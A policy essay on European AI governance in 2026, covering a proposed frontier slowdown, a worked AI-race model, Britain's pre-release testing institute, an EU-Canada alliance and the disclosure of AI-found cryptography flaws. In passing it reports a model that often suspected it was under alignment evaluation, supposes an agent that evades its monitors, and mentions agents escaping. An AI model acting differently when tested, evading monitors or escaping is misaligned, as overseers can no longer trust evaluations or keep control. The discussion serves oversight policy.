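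Safety had become work to share with foreign partners, and Europe no longer had to own the best model to benefit from AI. But von der Leyen did not give up the older aim. In the same speech, *State of the Union 2026 Address* (von der Leyen, 2026), she said that "only Europe can provide true sovereignty to Europeans". Ten weeks earlier, the Commission had written that the EU must develop its own frontier AI, and it has not withdrawn that statement.

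### Who wants to slow down

*Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the phrase "pace the frontier" to Dario Amodei. In an essay on 12 September, Amodei urged rival developers to improve their models more slowly and to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. He also wanted Washington to exempt developers from antitrust law so that they could coordinate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that competition already gives developers a reason to build safely.

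Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing the Commission's president copy Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale". Her suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown designed by the leading AI developers could also protect their lead against newcomers. A slowdown could still be right, but this risk is a reason for someone else to write its terms.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed von der Leyen's directness but told Soares and Jahangir what was still missing: clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a plan for a system that nobody can show to be under human control. This is the more useful criticism, because without a red line a developer can claim to be pacing itself no matter how fast it goes.

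Von der Leyen did not mention that the Commission could help by telling developers in advance which kinds of coordination it would accept, such as pausing at an agreed level of danger, and which it would still punish, such as fixing prices. It could do this without a European frontier model. The EU's treaties forbid agreements between companies that limit or control "technical development", which seems to cover a joint slowdown. An American exemption would not bind the Commission, which enforces European competition law.

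### What had followed by December

Von der Leyen named neither a date nor the companies she would invite. There appear to be no public reports that the meeting had happened by early December, though officials may have met developers privately.

Washington moved faster. At the end of September, AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since made voluntary commitments to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. A European government that wants to see the auditors' findings will have to ask for them or rely on the AI Office's power to demand documents.

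Some of the support within Europe for a slowdown also came from American companies. Forsdick (2026) reported in *‘Our industry sees the risks and is concerned’* that technology leaders in Europe had joined the calls, including Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in Britain, Ireland, northern Europe and Israel.

EU leaders held their first summit on AI in Dublin on 13 November. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, wanted them to discuss "competitiveness and AI sovereignty" and international cooperation on governing AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026). He invited one speaker for each topic: Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and the best-known scientist warning about AI.

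According to Stanciuc's *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (2026), competitiveness came first on the agenda, and the leaders also had to make time for Ukraine. Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) reported that they discussed how to build a European industry while making sure that companies develop AI responsibly. Europe has no frontier developer to slow down, so the leaders did not have to choose between the two aims.

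### The race model

If Europe did build one, would that make a slowdown harder? The best-known model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2013. It assumes that several teams are racing to build the first extremely powerful AI, and that only the winner's AI matters.

Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level.

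A team receives 1 point if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team is as happy with a rival's safe win as with its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level in equilibrium is

safety = lead over the nearest rival ÷ enmity

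up to a maximum of 1. An example shows why. Suppose an American leader has a capability of 1.5, its American rival has 1.1, and enmity is 0.8. The lead is 0.4, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 and scores 1.0. To match that, the rival would have to cut its own safety to 0.1, which would give it an expected 0.1 points. If it lets the leader win, it expects 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 points, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

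If the leader chose a higher safety level of 0.6, the rival could overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.2. The rival would do so because it would expect almost 0.2 points instead of 0.12. The leader therefore chooses 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster.

Both teams would do better if they agreed to take every precaution. The leader would still win, and its expected points would rise from 0.5 to 1, while its rival's would rise from 0.1 to 0.2. But the rival would then be tempted to cheat, because it could secretly cut its safety to just under 0.6, win the race and expect almost 0.6 points. This is the case for pacing, and for verifying it, since a promise to slow down is worth little unless somebody can check it.

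### An entrant that is far behind

Adding a European team to the example has very different effects depending on how good it is:

| Teams in the race | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two American teams (1.5 and 1.1) | 0.5 | 50% |
| A European team with 0.3 joins | 0.5 | 50% |
| A European team with 1.3 joins | 0.25 | 75% |
| The same team joins with enmity of 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |

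A team with a capability of 0.3 can't win even if it takes no precautions, so the leader ignores it. A team with a capability of 1.3 halves the leader's margin. A European project would therefore not make the race more dangerous until it could compete with the leader, and the danger would grow as it became more capable.

The last row extends the model slightly by giving one team a lower enmity than the others. If Europeans didn't much mind an American company winning, they would gain nothing by cutting corners to beat it, even if they were close behind. Episodes like the June order probably raise European enmity, since they make American success look more threatening.

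Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also consider teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, and there the number of teams matters directly. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1.5 and enmity is again 0.8, two teams choose a safety level of about 0.94 and three choose about 0.63, so the chance of disaster rises from 6% to 38%. This is a poor guide to Europe's position, because everyone can see that Mistral is behind.

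The paper's most surprising finding is that teams can become less careful when they know more about each other. With the same two teams, average safety falls from 0.94 to about 0.56 once both teams' capabilities are public. Governments that share test results might therefore do better to share information about dangers and remedies than a detailed ranking of who is ahead.

The numbers in the example are invented, and the model leaves out a lot. It has a single winner, while several companies sell frontier models today. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, so it leaves out the risk that a trailing developer's agents could escape or its weights could be misused. For an entrant at least six months behind, these worries seem more realistic than causing OpenAI to panic. Soares and Jahangir note that American officials who oppose a slowdown worry about China. A European developer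 would have to get much closer to the frontier before those officials worried about it too.

### How Britain got early access

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a country can help check frontier models without leading the race to build them. The British government set up the institute's forerunner in 2023. At a summit at Bletchley Park that November, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test models before release. The promise was voluntary, and Politico reported the following April that several companies had not yet kept it. Late in 2024, the institute and its American counterpart published the results of joint pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model.

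Such access had become routine by 2026, including for Mythos Preview and Fable 5. The institute was running Mythos 5 in late July, about six weeks before the Commission confirmed that ENISA had it. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes a pre-release test of Mythos 5.2.

In return, the institute accepts limits that a regulator would not. The British government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute is not a regulator. It can't stop a release or force a company to hand over a model. The memoranda that Britain signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 are not legally binding. Developers get expert testing and some credibility, and they can end the arrangement.

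Britain's success probably had causes besides skill. It also had Google DeepMind in London and close security ties with Washington, and it started early, when few governments had anyone who could test a frontier model. The evidence doesn't show how much each of these mattered, but Britain's slow progress at first suggests that friendship with Washington and a famous summit were not enough by themselves.

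Nor did skill protect Britain from Washington, since the June order, on its wording, barred British testers as well.

Early access is also becoming less informative. In 96% of cases in the institute's test, the early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Any country that copies the institute now will need better methods than Britain started with.

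### Could the EU copy it?

Unlike Britain, the EU has a legal right to evaluate models on its market. It mainly lacks staff, and perhaps developers' trust. If a developer shows the AI Office a worrying early result, that result could be used as evidence for a fine, a risk the developer doesn't face with British testers. The developer therefore has a reason to wait until the law forces it to share the result with the AI Office.

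One solution would be to separate testing from enforcement. The Commission plans to have its own evaluation capacity in 2027, and it could put the testers in a separate body that reports first to the developer and tells the AI Office only about serious dangers the developer has not fixed. Companies would probably share more with such a body before release. The drawback is that the AI Office might sometimes learn of a breach later, but this seems acceptable for models that are not yet on sale and that the AI Act may not cover.

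National security testing is harder to copy. Testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon may require secret knowledge about such weapons, which national governments hold in the EU. In 2025, France set up a national institute for AI evaluation and security that includes its cybersecurity agency. An EU body could leave the most sensitive tests to France and other countries with the right staff, provided they report the results to the other member states.

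Britain took well over a year to go from forming its first team to publishing tests of unreleased models. If the EU's testers take as long, they will be fully useful in the second half of 2028. Their legal powers or hiring people who have already done the job in London might shorten that.

### Canada and the price of an alliance

Canada was already looking for partners before von der Leyen's speech. In June it announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies. After the American order, Prime Minister Mark Carney said sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*).

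On 16 September, with Carney in the chamber, von der Leyen offered Canada a partnership that went far beyond joint testing. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists the aim of making Canada the EU's first "associate member". The two would create a common space for economic security, bring their defence industries together and form a "tech alliance". The Commission's outline lists cooperation on evaluation and early warning separately and does not explain what the tech alliance would do about AI.

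President Trump called the idea "laughable" the same day and threatened "very serious tariffs" or an end to trade with Europe, according to Digital Journal's *Canada alliance plan 'not against anyone', EU says after Trump threat* (2026). He also suggested that the arrangement could be a "hostile act" (Gillies, *'The most European of non-European countries'*, 2026). Canada and the EU did not back down. In late October, Arab News' *Carney, top EU official push Canada associate membership* (2026) described their joint push for membership and a wider alliance, and The Brussels Times reported a digital trade accord between them.

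Canada would be a useful partner on safety because it has some of the field's leading researchers and has had an AI safety institute since 2024. But associate membership is still a proposal, and its trade and defence parts could take years to negotiate. If safety work has to wait for them, a tariff dispute over cars could delay a warning about a dangerous model. The EU, Canada and Britain have belonged to an international network of AI safety institutes since November 2024, so they can run joint tests now.

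### What allies can tell each other

Confidentiality rules could obstruct a partnership on early warning. Suppose the AI Office learns from OpenAI's answers that a new kind of agent evades its monitors, and the British institute is about to test a similar model. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign "regulatory authorities", and only if the two sides have an agreement that protects it. The British institute is not a regulator, so on a plain reading the AI Office might not be able to share the finding. The institute relies on companies for its access and may need their consent before it tells the AI Office anything it has not published.

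An agreement with Britain and Canada could solve much of this. It should specify which bodies may receive a warning, how quickly they get it and what they may do with it. Developers could consent in advance to sharing serious safety findings, which would also spare them from answering the same questions in Brussels, London and Ottawa.

Some duplication is worth paying for. If one team has a 70% chance of finding a dangerous flaw, two fully independent teams have a 91% chance that at least one will find it:

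1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91

Two teams that run the same test in the same way will miss the same flaws, so the second team adds little. Allies should agree on which dangers to test and how to report results, but let their testers use different methods. In testing, Europe's wish for independence helps Americans as well as Europeans, because a European team with its own staff and computers can check a result that a developer or the US government would prefer not to question.

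Building a European frontier model would make that role more awkward. Testers who examine a rival's weights and methods learn things that would help a European developer. American companies would have reason to fear leaks, and they might suspect the EU of calling a model dangerous to help a European competitor. European governments could also be tempted to keep quiet about a flaw in a model they had paid for. Strictly separating testers from developers would reduce these problems, but Europe would find it easier to look neutral if it had no frontier model of its own.

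On the other hand, a country with nothing to offer may find that nobody listens to its testers. A capable European developer would be one of the companies that have to agree on a slowdown, which would give the EU a say in the agreement. The EU could also draw on the developer's engineers, who would know which promises are realistic. The EU already has some bargaining power from its market and its law. Getting Britain and Canada to make the same demands would add to that power and take less time than catching up with OpenAI.

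### Who learned about the weaknesses in cryptography

In December 2026, a dispute arose over who should be told first when AI finds something dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic had used their models to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments, private messages and state secrets, and had told the US government.

The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, then asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies did not announce a pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December. They wrote that they had restricted access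 to the findings, were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks, and saw no immediate threat to the public.

European governments learned of the weaknesses no later than the public statement. It is unclear whether the companies or the US government told any of them earlier, or whether any of them has the details.

Keeping the details secret for a while makes sense, because replacing a widely used encryption method takes much longer than fixing an ordinary bug. Software and equipment all over the world have to be changed, and attackers could exploit the weakness in the meantime. But Europe's banks may rely on the same mathematics as America's, and their engineers cannot start planning until someone tells them what to replace. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, since a weakness that endangers American secrets may help it read other people's. In 2013 the US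 standards agency advised against using one of its own random number generators after reports that the NSA had put a back door in it.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure and against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, keeping them secret mainly delays the people who would use them for defense.

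European law would probably not have forced the companies to disclose a mathematical discovery made inside a laboratory. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, but such a discovery is hard to describe as one. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are already exploiting, which does not cover the discovery either.

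A European laboratory might have found the same weaknesses and would presumably have told its own government first. The French or German government would then have had to decide when to tell the United States, and a French intelligence service would have been as tempted as the NSA to keep a useful weakness to itself. Defenders in every country would benefit from an agreement, made before the next discovery, to tell a few named cryptographers in each allied government about it at the same time. The EU could propose one to Britain and Canada now and invite the Americans to join.
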